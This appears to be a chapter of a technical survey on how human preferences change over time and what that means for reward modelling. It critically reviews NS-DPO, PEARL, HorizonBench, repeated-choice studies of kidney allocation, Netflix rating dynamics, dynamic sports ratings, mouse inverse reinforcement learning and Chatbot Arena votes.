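### A quarter-turn in eight weights

In the artificial problem, each prompt is a list of four random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are 16 possible answers. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features. For the first 33 of 100 time steps, the true weights are (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). They then rotate gradually by 90 degrees, reach (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) at step 66 and stay there. Each step provides 20 comparisons, and the test uses 100 new comparisons from step 101.

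We can work out which discount factor the theory recommends. The weight vector always has length 2, so a quarter-turn moves it along an arc of length π, which is the variation budget. With eight weights and $T=101$,

$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8\times 101}} \approx 0.94$$

In the simulations, accuracy stayed above 80% for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97. The recommended value therefore works, but so do very different ones. At 0.5, the fit has about as much information as 60 equally weighted comparisons. At 0.97, nearly a third of the weight goes to comparisons from before the new preference settled. Accuracy is an insensitive measure here because it depends only on whether the model ranks each pair correctly, not on errors in the size of the reward gap.

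Ordinary DPO, which pools all the data, did worst. A sliding window over only the last 33 steps, during which preferences were stable, eventually did about as well as NS-DPO. A 10-step window reached similar accuracy but needed more training, and windows long enough to include some of the change did worse.

The features also affect what counts as a bad score. Under the formula as printed, the final weights rank the 16 answers in the same order for every prompt. The initial weights give that order for about half of the prompts and the reverse order for the rest. A model that had learned only the initial preference would therefore score about 50%, even though the weights had turned by 90 degrees.

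### Survey answers from two countries

For the language-model tests, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, released in 2023. They compared NS-DPO with ordinary DPO, the related method IPO, and a version of DPO with the time step included in the prompt. They again measured accuracy on new pairs, judged by the preferences at step 101.

The first dataset uses survey questions about global issues. Labels come from the answers of people in the United States for the first third of the record and people in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third. In the middle third, the researchers mix the two countries' choice probabilities, gradually shifting the weight from the United States to the other country. NS-DPO scored above 60% for all three countries, while the methods that ignore time scored around 55%.

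These figures are hard to compare with a perfect score. If 40% of a country's respondents chose one answer and 20% chose another, the dataset gives the first a 2/3 probability of being preferred. If the test labels are random draws from these probabilities, even a perfect model would be right only 67% of the time on that pair. The dataset also includes only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, which makes the change larger than it would be for a typical question. Finally, the data imitate a population whose membership changes rather than individuals who change their minds, and there is no evidence that one person's opinions would move along the same path.

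Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped. In principle it should help, because the date is then no longer hidden context and the model could learn a different preference for each period. One possible reason it helped so little is that step 101 never appears in training, so the model has to learn that the latest steps are the best guide to it, whereas NS-DPO builds that assumption into the loss.

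### Switching the reward model that supplies the labels

In the second dataset, preferences change suddenly. One reward model, PairRM, labels 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers up to a change point, and another, ArmoRM, labels them from then on. The researchers also varied the share of training pairs on which the two models disagree, from 50% to 100%.

The date of the change matters so much because it affects the share of the training weight that falls on labels from the new reward model. The table gives this share with pooling and with the discount factor of 0.95 that Son and colleagues used.

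| Change at step | Pooled | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

The new labels never have a majority of the weight with pooling, but always do with discounting, even when they make up only a fifth of the data. In the experiments, the gap between NS-DPO and the other methods widened to as much as 20 percentage points as the change in preferences moved closer to the present. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout.

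Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally well when the reward models disagreed on at most 70% of the pairs. Many old labels are still correct in that case. With a change at step 51 and 70% disagreement, 65% of all the training labels match the new preference, compared with only 20% when the change comes at step 81 and disagreement is 100%. Son and colleagues describe outdated labels as noise to a method that ignores time, but in the second case most of the labels contradict the new preference.

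The largest differences come from datasets in which almost every pair changes its label. To build them, the researchers had to select pairs on which the reward models disagree. A person who starts to prefer shorter answers would still agree with her earlier self about many pairs, such as when one of the answers is wrong.

Recency weighting didn't measurably reduce accuracy when preferences didn't change. This is a little surprising, because a discount factor of 0.95 leaves 10,000 comparisons with about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted ones. That was probably enough for this task, so recency weighting could still reduce accuracy with less data. A small loss could also have gone unnoticed, because the test set had only 500 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points.

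### A gradual move from helpfulness to safety

The third dataset uses prompts that invite harmful answers. Two outputs of ArmoRM supply the labels, one scoring helpfulness and the other safety. Some versions switch suddenly from the first to the second. In these, Son and colleagues set the discount factor from the date of the change $t_{cp}$:

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\ln 100}{100-t_{cp}}$$

For a change at step 81, this gives a discount factor of 0.76, and labels from before the change keep only 0.4% of the total weight. NS-DPO then does almost the same thing as discarding those labels. Its advantage over DPO in these tests shows how much it helps to know when preferences changed. The language-model tests also didn't include the sliding window, so we can't tell from them whether discounting works better than dropping old comparisons.

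Another version moves gradually from helpfulness to safety, and NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points on it. But the printed formula for this change appears to run backwards. From step 33 up to step 66, it gives the reward as

$$r_{\text{help}}\,\frac{t-33}{33} + r_{\text{safe}}\left(1-\frac{t-33}{33}\right)$$

with pure helpfulness before this period and pure safety after it. At step 33 the formula gives pure safety. By step 65 it has moved back to 97% helpfulness, and at step 66 the reward jumps to safety again. The two weights are probably swapped by mistake. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the last change was a sudden switch, and the result says little about gradual drift. The code is public, so it could settle which version the researchers ran. Recency weighting should help in both cases, because the last third of the labels is the same.

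Even with the formula corrected, preferences stop changing well before the test, as they do in the survey data and the artificial problem. At a discount factor of 0.95, more than 80% of the weight falls on the final, stable period. None of these experiments tests preferences that are still changing when training stops.

*PREFER* (2026) tests a system for personalised summaries of reviews while the user's preference is changing. The simulated user's interest shifts at a steady rate from one aspect of the reviews to another. The system updates its estimate after each interaction, and the researchers compare the estimate with the true weights throughout the shift. Both versions tested lagged behind the change, but the one that chose partly at random which evidence to show recovered better afterwards. *PREFER* suggests that random choice keeps the system from locking in its early selections.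 This fits the earlier argument for occasionally testing an option that the user once disliked.

### What a score for the last period hides

Son and colleagues score every method by the preferences at step 101, so a method is never penalized for completely forgetting the old preferences. That is appropriate if the change is permanent. If preferences alternated, a model that had forgotten the old ones would be wrong as soon as they returned, and the test would not show it. The score also leaves out how well a method would have served users before step 101, so two methods can have the same final accuracy even if one would have served users badly for 30 steps longer.

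*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies the opposite problem, which is what a model loses when developers apply DPO to one set of preferences after another. Because average accuracy can hide large differences between individual examples, the paper tracks a margin for each pair, based on how much more probable the model makes the chosen answer than the rejected one, adjusted for length. A margin can shrink a lot before the ranking flips, so it can reveal a loss that accuracy misses.

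Son and colleagues also assume that the mix of prompts stays the same. In earlier examples, a fixed fit was most inaccurate when the prompts changed together with the preferences. Researchers can test this case with *AIF-Gen*, a platform for generating synthetic preference data, which lets them change the prompts, the preferences or both, either in sudden steps or at a limited speed. They still have to choose how the two changes are related.

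### Reversing real ratings

*PEARL* uses real ratings and simulates only the change in preferences. In its source data, 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. A small neural network first learns from part of these ratings. The researchers then reverse the ratings of some users, so that those users' favourite answers become their least favourite. Next, the network repeatedly picks one of four answers for a user, receiving only that user's rating of the answer it picked. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers at the end, rescaled to 0–1. Always picking the best answer would score 0.875.

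| Users reversed | Random choice | Never updated | Updated, no exploration | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

The model that never updates loses about 0.06 for each additional quarter of the users whose preferences reverse. When half of them have reversed, it does no better than chance, because its bad choices for those users cancel its good choices for the rest. When more than half have reversed, it does worse than chance. The updated models do worst when half of the users have reversed, perhaps because the network shares what it learns across users and the data are most contradictory at that point.

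PEARL adds two mechanisms to plain updating. It explores more for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly, and when a rating is far from its prediction, it increases its uncertainty only for the features involved in that error. The second mechanism addresses the problem that one discount factor can't suit both a taste that changes and one that doesn't. With preferences reversed for half of the users, it adds 0.025 to the score. Plain updating adds 0.060, so most of the improvement over the frozen model comes from continuing to learn. Without any reversal, PEARL scored 0.681 and plain updating 0.684.

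The experiment is a weaker test of selective forgetting than it seems, because it reverses all of a user's ratings at once. Selective forgetting is motivated by users who change in only some respects, such as one who begins to want longer answers but cares about accuracy as much as before. Here the drift is partial only in that other users don't change. The comparison with sliding windows is also hard to generalise. The best window scored only 0.560, but it held 1,000 interactions from 1,500 users, or less than one per user on average. A window of that size could work well for a single user. The plain updated model also trains on at most the latest 2,000 interactions, so none of the updated models in the table is a fully pooled fit.

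*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights a person puts on competing goals as hidden variables that change with the situation, and its agent infers the current weights as it acts. If a person's priorities depend on context and come back when the context does, a method of this kind could reuse what it learned earlier, which recency weighting would have discarded.

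### Newer models that read the history

Later studies have tested newer language models on a different task. *HorizonBench* (2026) gives a model a user's history and has it choose what the user would want now, whereas Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on dated comparisons. Some of the user's preferences change during the history, and one of the wrong options matches the outdated preference.

The researchers tested 25 models on the benchmark's 4,245 questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Models can score below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five other models had answered wrongly without the history, which removed every question with an obvious answer.

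All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on stable ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong, it picked the outdated preference 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% if it had chosen among the four wrong options at random. Both differences suggest a real difficulty with updating, but they are small next to the overall error rate, so most of the mistakes would remain even if the models handled changed preferences as well as stable ones.

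## The same people asked the same question again

In simulations, researchers decide how preferences change. To find out whether real preferences change, they can ask the same people the same question on different days.

### Who should get the kidney

Keswani and colleagues described each hypothetical kidney patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions about 45 hours apart. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients and features each time so people would be less likely to recognise a repeat.

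In the two easiest repeated cases, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. The 404 participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case, and did so more often when the features conflicted more.

These percentages count the answers that differ from a person's more common answer to the same case, so they understate how often two answers disagree. Someone who picks one patient 80% of the time departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, but two of her answers disagree with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2$, or 32%. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would score about 34% on average rather than 50%, because one patient usually gets more than half the picks by chance. The average for the least stable case is more than half the score expected from guessing.

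People's answers were less stable when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores, when they used more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The link with similar scores doesn't support this conclusion, because a Bradley-Terry chooser with constant weights is also inconsistent mainly when the reward gap is small.

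### What two kinds of repeat can separate

Repeating a question both within a session and between sessions can tell drift from noise, as an earlier example showed. We can derive from first principles that it also measures how far a person's choice probability moved. Suppose she picks patient A with probability $p_1$ in one session and $p_2$ in another, and her answers are otherwise independent. Two answers from the same session disagree with an average probability of

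$$D_{\text{within}} = p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)$$

and two answers from different sessions disagree with probability

$$D_{\text{between}} = p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}} = (p_1-p_2)^2$$

Noise that stays the same raises the within-session and between-session disagreement rates equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In an invented example, a person picks patient A 90% of the time in the first session and 60% in the second. Two of her answers disagree 33% of the time on average when they come from the same session, and 42% of the time when they come from different sessions. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 0.3 change in her probability of picking patient A.

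The difference doesn't show whether the preference or β changed. But a fall from 90% to 40% can't come from β alone, because less consistent choices only move the probability towards 50%.

Repeating a question after gaps of different lengths can also separate passing moods from lasting changes. In the next invented example, a person has a 90% chance of picking the patient she currently prefers. The table gives the chance that two of her answers disagree. In the second row, a mood reverses her preference on one day in 15. In the third row, her preference has a 3.5% chance of reversing between consecutive sessions, and each reversal lasts until the next one.

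| Cause of changed answers | Same session | Next session | Four sessions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Noise and passing moods | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| Noise and lasting changes | 18% | 20% | 26% |

Keswani and colleagues collected the repeats needed for this analysis, but their stability score pools repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so it can't separate the 6 to 20% into noise and drift. Their attendance figures imply about 10,000 pairs of answers from the same session. If the pairs were independent, an average disagreement rate of 18% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The standard error would be somewhat larger because each person contributes many pairs. For a single person with five sessions, it would be about 7 points, so the method could reveal drift in the group but rarely in an individual.

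If people remember an answer from a few minutes earlier and repeat it, the rate within sessions will understate the noise, and the difference between the two rates will look like drift.

### A smaller study with more sessions

The kidney experiment followed a smaller one reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, again with 60 comparisons per session and six repeated cases. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated cases.

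When nearly everyone agreed on a case, people departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time or less. On the four cases that divided participants most, they did so 10 to 14% of the time (the abstract gives 10 to 18%). In one of these cases, the two patients received 53% and 47% of all answers, yet individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been guessing. The near-even split therefore came mostly from differences between people rather than from individuals changing their answers.

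Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and checked how often two models predicted the same choice. In the second study, models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. Models fitted to a simulated chooser who always followed one fixed rule agreed 89% of the time. Fitting the models to so few choices could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between one person's models.

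Boerstler and colleagues treat the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated chooser never makes a noisy choice, and noise would also reduce agreement between the models. A fairer baseline would add noise at the rate measured within sessions. This is possible for the second study, which repeated each case twice per session, but they report only a pooled stability figure.

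### Models that age

Keswani and colleagues also checked whether agreement between a person's models depended on the time between sessions. They compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew (Spearman rank correlation −0.12). The sign and the figure both show this decline, although their text calls the correlation positive.

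This decline is the study's best evidence of drift, because errors from fitting a model to 60 choices should reduce agreement equally at every gap. But the time gap accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranks. The decline could also have occurred because people became less careful over time. Widely separated pairs of sessions are more likely to include the last one, so carelessness would lower their agreement even if preferences hadn't changed. Comparing agreement between the first two sessions with agreement between the last two, which are about as far apart, would help to check this.

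The researchers then split participants at the median by how stable their answers were, and again by how stable their models were. The least stable group was the 153 people in the lower half on both measures, and the most stable was the 147 in the upper half on both. The models fitted to each person used a neural network to score patients and the Bradley-Terry formula to predict choices. Their error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's data together, the difference was 5 points. This pooled model was less accurate for every group, probably because it couldn't capture individual differences.

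Noisy choices are hard to predict even when preferences are constant, so a higher error rate doesn't by itself show that preferences changed. The more relevant tests measured the errors that a model trained on one session made on later sessions. In three of four such tests on the least stable group, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training. The fourth, which used models trained on the second session, fell just short of significance.

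The appendix gives regression coefficients from which we can calculate the size of this effect. For individual Bradley-Terry models trained on the first session, they imply these error rates:

| Group | 10th question after training | 240th question |
|---|---|---|
| Most stable | 15% | 17% |
| Least stable | 27% | 31% |

Most of the gap between the groups appears almost immediately after training, and it grows by only about 2 points after that. Over this short period, most of a fixed reward estimate's errors on the least stable people would occur because their choices are hard to predict from the start, and relatively few because the estimate was out of date.

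Another result gives weaker evidence of drift than it seems to. In the least stable group, a measure of how far people's feature weights had moved rose strongly from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74. But the measure is a running total of squared changes, so it cannot fall, and fitting errors alone would make it rise.

### Fatigue, learning and changes of mind

People with stable answers relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have tired of the task and ignored minor features to save effort, or may have worked out what mattered to them as they made more choices. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow the second kind of change but perhaps not the first.

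Researchers should be able to tell fatigue from learning, because fatigue should build up over the 22 minutes of a typical session and largely disappear after two days' rest, while learning should last. It is harder to separate the effect of answering many questions from the effect of time, because the number of questions answered and the time elapsed both increase from session to session. Researchers could add a comparison group that takes only the first and last sessions. If this group changes less over the same number of days, answering the questions probably caused part of the change in the original group.

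In other settings, too, repeated participation can affect people. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some used models personalised to them and others used an ordinary model. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalisation. Without the group using the ordinary model, the researchers could have mistaken these changes for effects of personalisation.

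Carelessness explains some changed answers, but probably not most of them. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer, in one case 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1, which suggests that people were hesitating over a hard decision rather than clicking hastily. Haste may matter more for some people, since the least stable group in the larger study answered faster than people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable.

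A person may also have no preference about the question at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use the term "non-attitudes" for answers people give without holding a real opinion. If someone answers almost at random, their answers to a repeated question will differ about half the time, both within a session and between sessions. A test that repeats questions only on different days can't distinguish near-random answers from a preference that keeps changing.

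Keswani and colleagues asked people who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. By one measure, the people with the most stable answers gave the reports that matched their fitted weights least well, because they named many features as important but relied on few. The difference between groups was only marginally significant, but it suggests that we can't rely on self-reports alone to explain why people changed their answers.

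### From days to months

The kidney experiments cover too little time to show how preferences change over months. In the larger experiment, people who completed all five sessions took just over eight days on average. About two thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, so the results describe people willing to continue, who may have been more careful than those who stopped. The participants were not medical professionals, and no real patient depended on their answers. Doctors might be more consistent because they have already thought about such cases, or less consistent because they see more considerations on each side.

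Answers can be much less stable over longer gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly correlated when he asked them again months later. Weak correlation over months can come from non-attitudes, where people answer without having a real opinion, as well as from real changes in opinion. Measuring how much each contributes requires repeating the questions over a short interval.

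*HorizonBench* includes a newer record of this kind, in which 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences seven times over 13 weeks, using a seven-point scale. Some items were based on economists' measures of willingness to take risks and to wait for rewards, but people rated these preferences instead of making choices with money at stake. About 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they are closer to the people who label chatbot answers than to the general public.

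Participants also named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, before and after the experience. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of these ratings moved by at least 3 points. By this definition, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences. This share depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 70% with a threshold of 1 point and 7% with a threshold of 4.

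Noise alone could produce a similar figure. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving 3 points for no lasting reason, about 18% of events would meet the definition. An average of 2.2 ratings would move in those events, but the actual average was 2.6. The ratings therefore moved together more than they would under independent noise, either because the events changed related preferences or because some participants were careless.

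Cancelled or postponed events offer a way to check this. Participants also rated six preferences before and after those events, but the expected experience had not happened. If just as many of those ratings changed, the planned events probably caused little of the change. The researchers left these cases out of their estimate, but the data are public.

An analyst could also use the 52 recurring items to check whether ratings differ more after 12 weeks than after two. Since nobody rated an item twice on the same day, the analyst would have to estimate the noise by extrapolating from the shorter gaps.

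### Going back to the raters

Researchers have begun to repeat questions about chatbot answers too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If noise caused all the disagreement, we would expect this result from people who pick the answer they prefer 80% of the time, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Some of the remaining 32% may be ties, because people could also rate two answers as about the same.

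Consistency was low when people had first called an answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one answer was much better. This gives cleaner labels, but small changes in preference would show up first in the close comparisons they removed.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating questions in preference datasets and excluding or down-weighting answers that show no stable preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two existing datasets, the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. In data collected over a long period, such a filter could also remove people who changed their minds. Measuring consistency within a session would avoid this.

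In other proposals, people judge an answer again after they have used it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that collects a rating after a chatbot conversation and another when a related email appears. In a two-week trial, eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, with about 44 hours between the first and second rating. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had relied on a chatbot when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

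In cases like this, people learned something about the answer, and their underlying preferences may have stayed the same. They may have wanted accurate information all along and discovered that they hadn't received it. What they learned is hidden context if it isn't included in the reward model's input.

The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045). They warn that hindsight may have influenced the later ratings and that the prompts may have made people more critical. If many first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, noise would also lower more ratings than it raised.

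*Long-term Measurements* (2026) goes further and proposes using long-term measurements in training itself, as constraints or as part of the reward, and calls for preference datasets that cover longer periods. Finding the same raters again is feasible, since *PRISM-X* (2026) recruited 530 people who had rated chatbot answers in an earlier project. They compared four models, including one trained on their own earlier ratings, in new conversations. If they had also repeated some of the original comparisons, twice in one sitting, the researchers could have estimated how much the group's preferences had changed since the first project.

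## Records of real behaviour over months and years

Most repeated-choice experiments last days or weeks, but companies and sports leagues keep dated records that cover whole seasons or years. Nobody knows the true reward behind the recorded choices, so researchers usually compare fixed and time-varying estimates by how well they predict later behaviour.

### Six years of film ratings

In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) analysed more than 100 million dated ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. The average rating jumped from about 3.4 to above 3.6 stars in early 2004, and films also got higher ratings as they aged.

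His simplest model adds up the overall average and the usual deviations of the user and the film from it. He then let these quantities change over time, one after another. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on later ratings by the same users.

| What may change over time | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Each film's average | 0.9771 |
| Also a steady trend in each user's average | 0.9731 |
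| Also a separate shift for each user on each day | 0.9605 |
| Also how strongly each user responds to a film's general appeal | 0.9555 |

About half of the improvement comes from the daily shifts. Ratings that one user gives on the same day tend to cluster around a single value. Koren suggests this may be due to the user's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account. He found no weekly or seasonal cycles that clearly improved the predictions.

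These models can't match films to individual tastes. For that, Koren describes each film by a list of numbers $q_i$, which may correspond to traits such as the amount of action, and each user by a matching list of tastes $p_u$. Apart from a term for which films the user chose to rate, the time-varying version predicts

$$\hat r_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i^\top p_u(t)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_i(t)$ is the film's popularity and $b_u(t)$ is the user's generosity. The user's tastes can follow a trend and also shift for a day, while the film's traits stay fixed.

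With 200 numbers per film and user, the error was 0.8911 for the fixed version and 0.8799 for the time-varying one. With only 20 numbers, the time-varying version's error was 0.8891, still lower than the fixed version's with 200. But the fixed version achieved 0.089 of the total improvement of 0.100 over the simplest model. The time-varying version lets popularity, generosity and tastes change at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gain came from changing tastes.

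A change in generosity moves all of a user's ratings equally, so it doesn't affect which films she prefers, but it can still bias a fixed fit. Suppose a user likes horror films and comedies equally, but rated horror films in a strict year and comedies in a generous one. A fixed fit would give comedies a higher estimated reward.

### Why discounting old ratings made predictions worse

Koren also tried giving recent ratings more weight, using various exponential decay rates in two kinds of model. Predictions improved as he weakened the decay and were best with no decay, though he gives no error figures for these runs. The result can't be due to old test data, because each user's test ratings came after their training ratings.

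Old ratings remain useful partly because many old preferences persist. They also carry information about the films. If many people gave two films similar ratings within a few days, the films probably appeal to similar tastes, whether the ratings date from 2001 or 2005. The average user rated only about 200 of the 17,770 films, so discounting old ratings wastes scarce evidence.

Daily moods make recent ratings even less informative. Suppose a user rates films on 40 evenly spaced days, and her mood shifts all of a day's ratings by an amount with standard deviation $m$. Her general standard also moves steadily, by a total of $D$ over the whole period. If we ignore other noise, averaging all 40 days estimates her latest standard with a mean squared error of about $D^2/4 + m^2/40$, while averaging only the last four days gives about $D^2/400 + m^2/4$. Averaging all 40 days is therefore better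 unless her standard has moved by more than about $0.95m$.

Koren's other main model does use decay, but in a different place. It predicts a user's rating of a film from her ratings of similar films, and multiplies the influence of a rating from date $t_j$ by

$$e^{-\kappa_u|t-t_j|}$$

where the model learns a separate decay rate $\kappa_u$ for each user. When it learns which films are similar, however, it gives errors from all dates equal weight. The time-varying version reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885, although part of this gain may come from letting the averages change too.

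Recency weighting can help if it applies only to the preferences that drift, which is the idea behind PEARL's selective forgetting. Uniform discounting worked well in the simulations by Son and colleagues because the preference behind all the labels changed at once and thousands of newer comparisons were available to learn from.

### What happened in early 2004

Koren considered three explanations for the jump in average ratings. Netflix may have become better at matching people with films, users may have started to give higher ratings in general, or newer customers may have been less demanding. He rejected the last explanation because people who had rated films before 2003 also gave higher ratings from early 2004.

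To compare the other two explanations, Koren split the predictions of his time-varying model into a part due to matching, $q_i^\top p_u(t)$, and a part due to general popularity and generosity. The matching part rose steadily from early 2004, while the general part jumped once. He concluded that matching had improved, but that something else had also shifted the rating scale. He suggested that Netflix might have changed the labels on its stars, and lecture slides from UC San Diego attribute the jump to a change in the company's interface. If that is right, a change in how Netflix asked for ratings looked like a change in people's opinions.

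The rise in ratings with a film's age also seems to come mostly from matching. Among films at least 1,500 days old, the matching part kept rising with age but the general part did not. Koren's explanation is that people watch new films even when they don't suit them, but choose older ones more carefully. Average ratings can therefore rise without any change in the films or people's tastes.

### Teams whose strength changes

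Sports results have the same form as pairwise preferences, with dates and a clear winner. Cattelan, Varin and Firth (2013), in *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments*, compared fixed and time-varying models on one season of American basketball and one of Italian football. Their fixed model gives each team one strength for the season, plus a common home advantage. In the time-varying model, a team has separate strengths at home and away, each following a discounted average of its past results:

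$$a_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\beta_{\text{s}}\,r$$

Here $r$ is the latest result, $\beta_{\text{s}}$ converts results into strength, and $\lambda$ controls how fast old results lose influence. For basketball, the best $\lambda$ was 0.043 at home and 0.025 away. At these values, a result loses half of its weight after about 16 more home games or 27 more away games, in a season with 41 of each.

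Cattelan and colleagues tested both models by predicting the second half of each season one match day at a time, refitting the models after each day. For basketball they used the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for giving each team an even chance. For football they used a similar score that accounts for draws. The last column gives the score for always predicting the first-half frequencies of home and away wins (and draws in football).

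| Sport | Matches predicted | Fixed | Time-varying | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 638 | 0.409 | 0.421 | 0.497 |
| Football | 198 | 0.450 | 0.451 | 0.468 |

The fixed model did slightly better in basketball and about equally well in football. Cattelan and colleagues also report that their time-varying model fits the basketball data far better than a model that gives every team the same constant strength (log-likelihoods of −752 and −831). That comparison shows that some teams are better than others, but not that any team's strength changed.

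The prediction test doesn't isolate the effect of drift either. The time-varying model has only four parameters for basketball, starts all teams as equals and gives a win over the weakest team as much credit as a win over the strongest. The fixed model has 31 parameters and accounts for the strength of each opponent. A time-varying model that also accounted for opponents' strength might have predicted better.

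Bong and colleagues applied their smoothed Bradley-Terry model to the 2011 to 2015 American football seasons. They compared its final rankings with published Elo ratings, which also account for the margin of victory. The two lists shared between six and ten of their top ten teams each season. This agreement makes the smoothed rankings plausible, but it can't show whether smoothing beats a fixed fit, because the paper didn't include one for these data.

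These results can't show how fast tastes change, because a team's strength is its performance, not anyone's preference, and it changes for reasons such as injuries and tiredness. They do show that a fixed fit can predict well even when scores are unlikely to be constant, as long as it is updated with new match results. The estimated strengths also don't affect which teams meet next, whereas a recommender's estimates affect which items users see next.

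### Mice whose goals change within seconds

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) applied IRL with a changing reward to mice exploring a dark labyrinth. Two groups of ten mice could move freely for seven hours through its 127 junctions and end points. One group was thirsty and could find water at one end point, while the other was not thirsty and had no water in the maze.

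Estimating a separate reward for every place at every second would take too much data. Ashwood and colleagues instead assume that a few maps of the maze, each giving every place a fixed value, combine with weights that change gradually:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_{k,s}$$

Here $u_{k,s}$ is the value of place $s$ on map $k$, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map at time $t$. The method alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, and it penalizes abrupt changes in the weights.

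The analysis used 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, with a fifth of each set kept for testing. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high value at the water and another with a high value at the maze entrance, which leads home. Water was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave value to many places in the maze but not to home.

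A change in β alone can't reverse a preference, so it can't explain the switch from water to home. On the test trips, the model with a changing reward predicted the mice's moves much better than two standard IRL methods with a fixed reward. Part of this advantage may come from the study's design, because Ashwood and colleagues selected trips with similar timing and chose their model's settings by its performance on held-out trips.

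The result also depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes how thirsty a mouse is, a single fixed reward could make it seek water and then go home. Later work partly takes this approach. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let rewards and behaviour depend on what an animal has already done, and report better results than with models that ignore this history. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) finds that sudden steps describe animals' changing goals better than gradual change does.

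These goals change within a single trip and reset on the next, so discounting older trips would not help. Thirst or the time since the trip began is the hidden context to add.

### Votes on language models that stayed the same

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and either pick the better one or say both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average base of 17.1%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

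If people's standards rose while their relative preferences stayed the same, a Bradley-Terry fit to the votes with a winner would remain accurate, but a model trained to predict whether people find an answer acceptable would start to overestimate how often they do.

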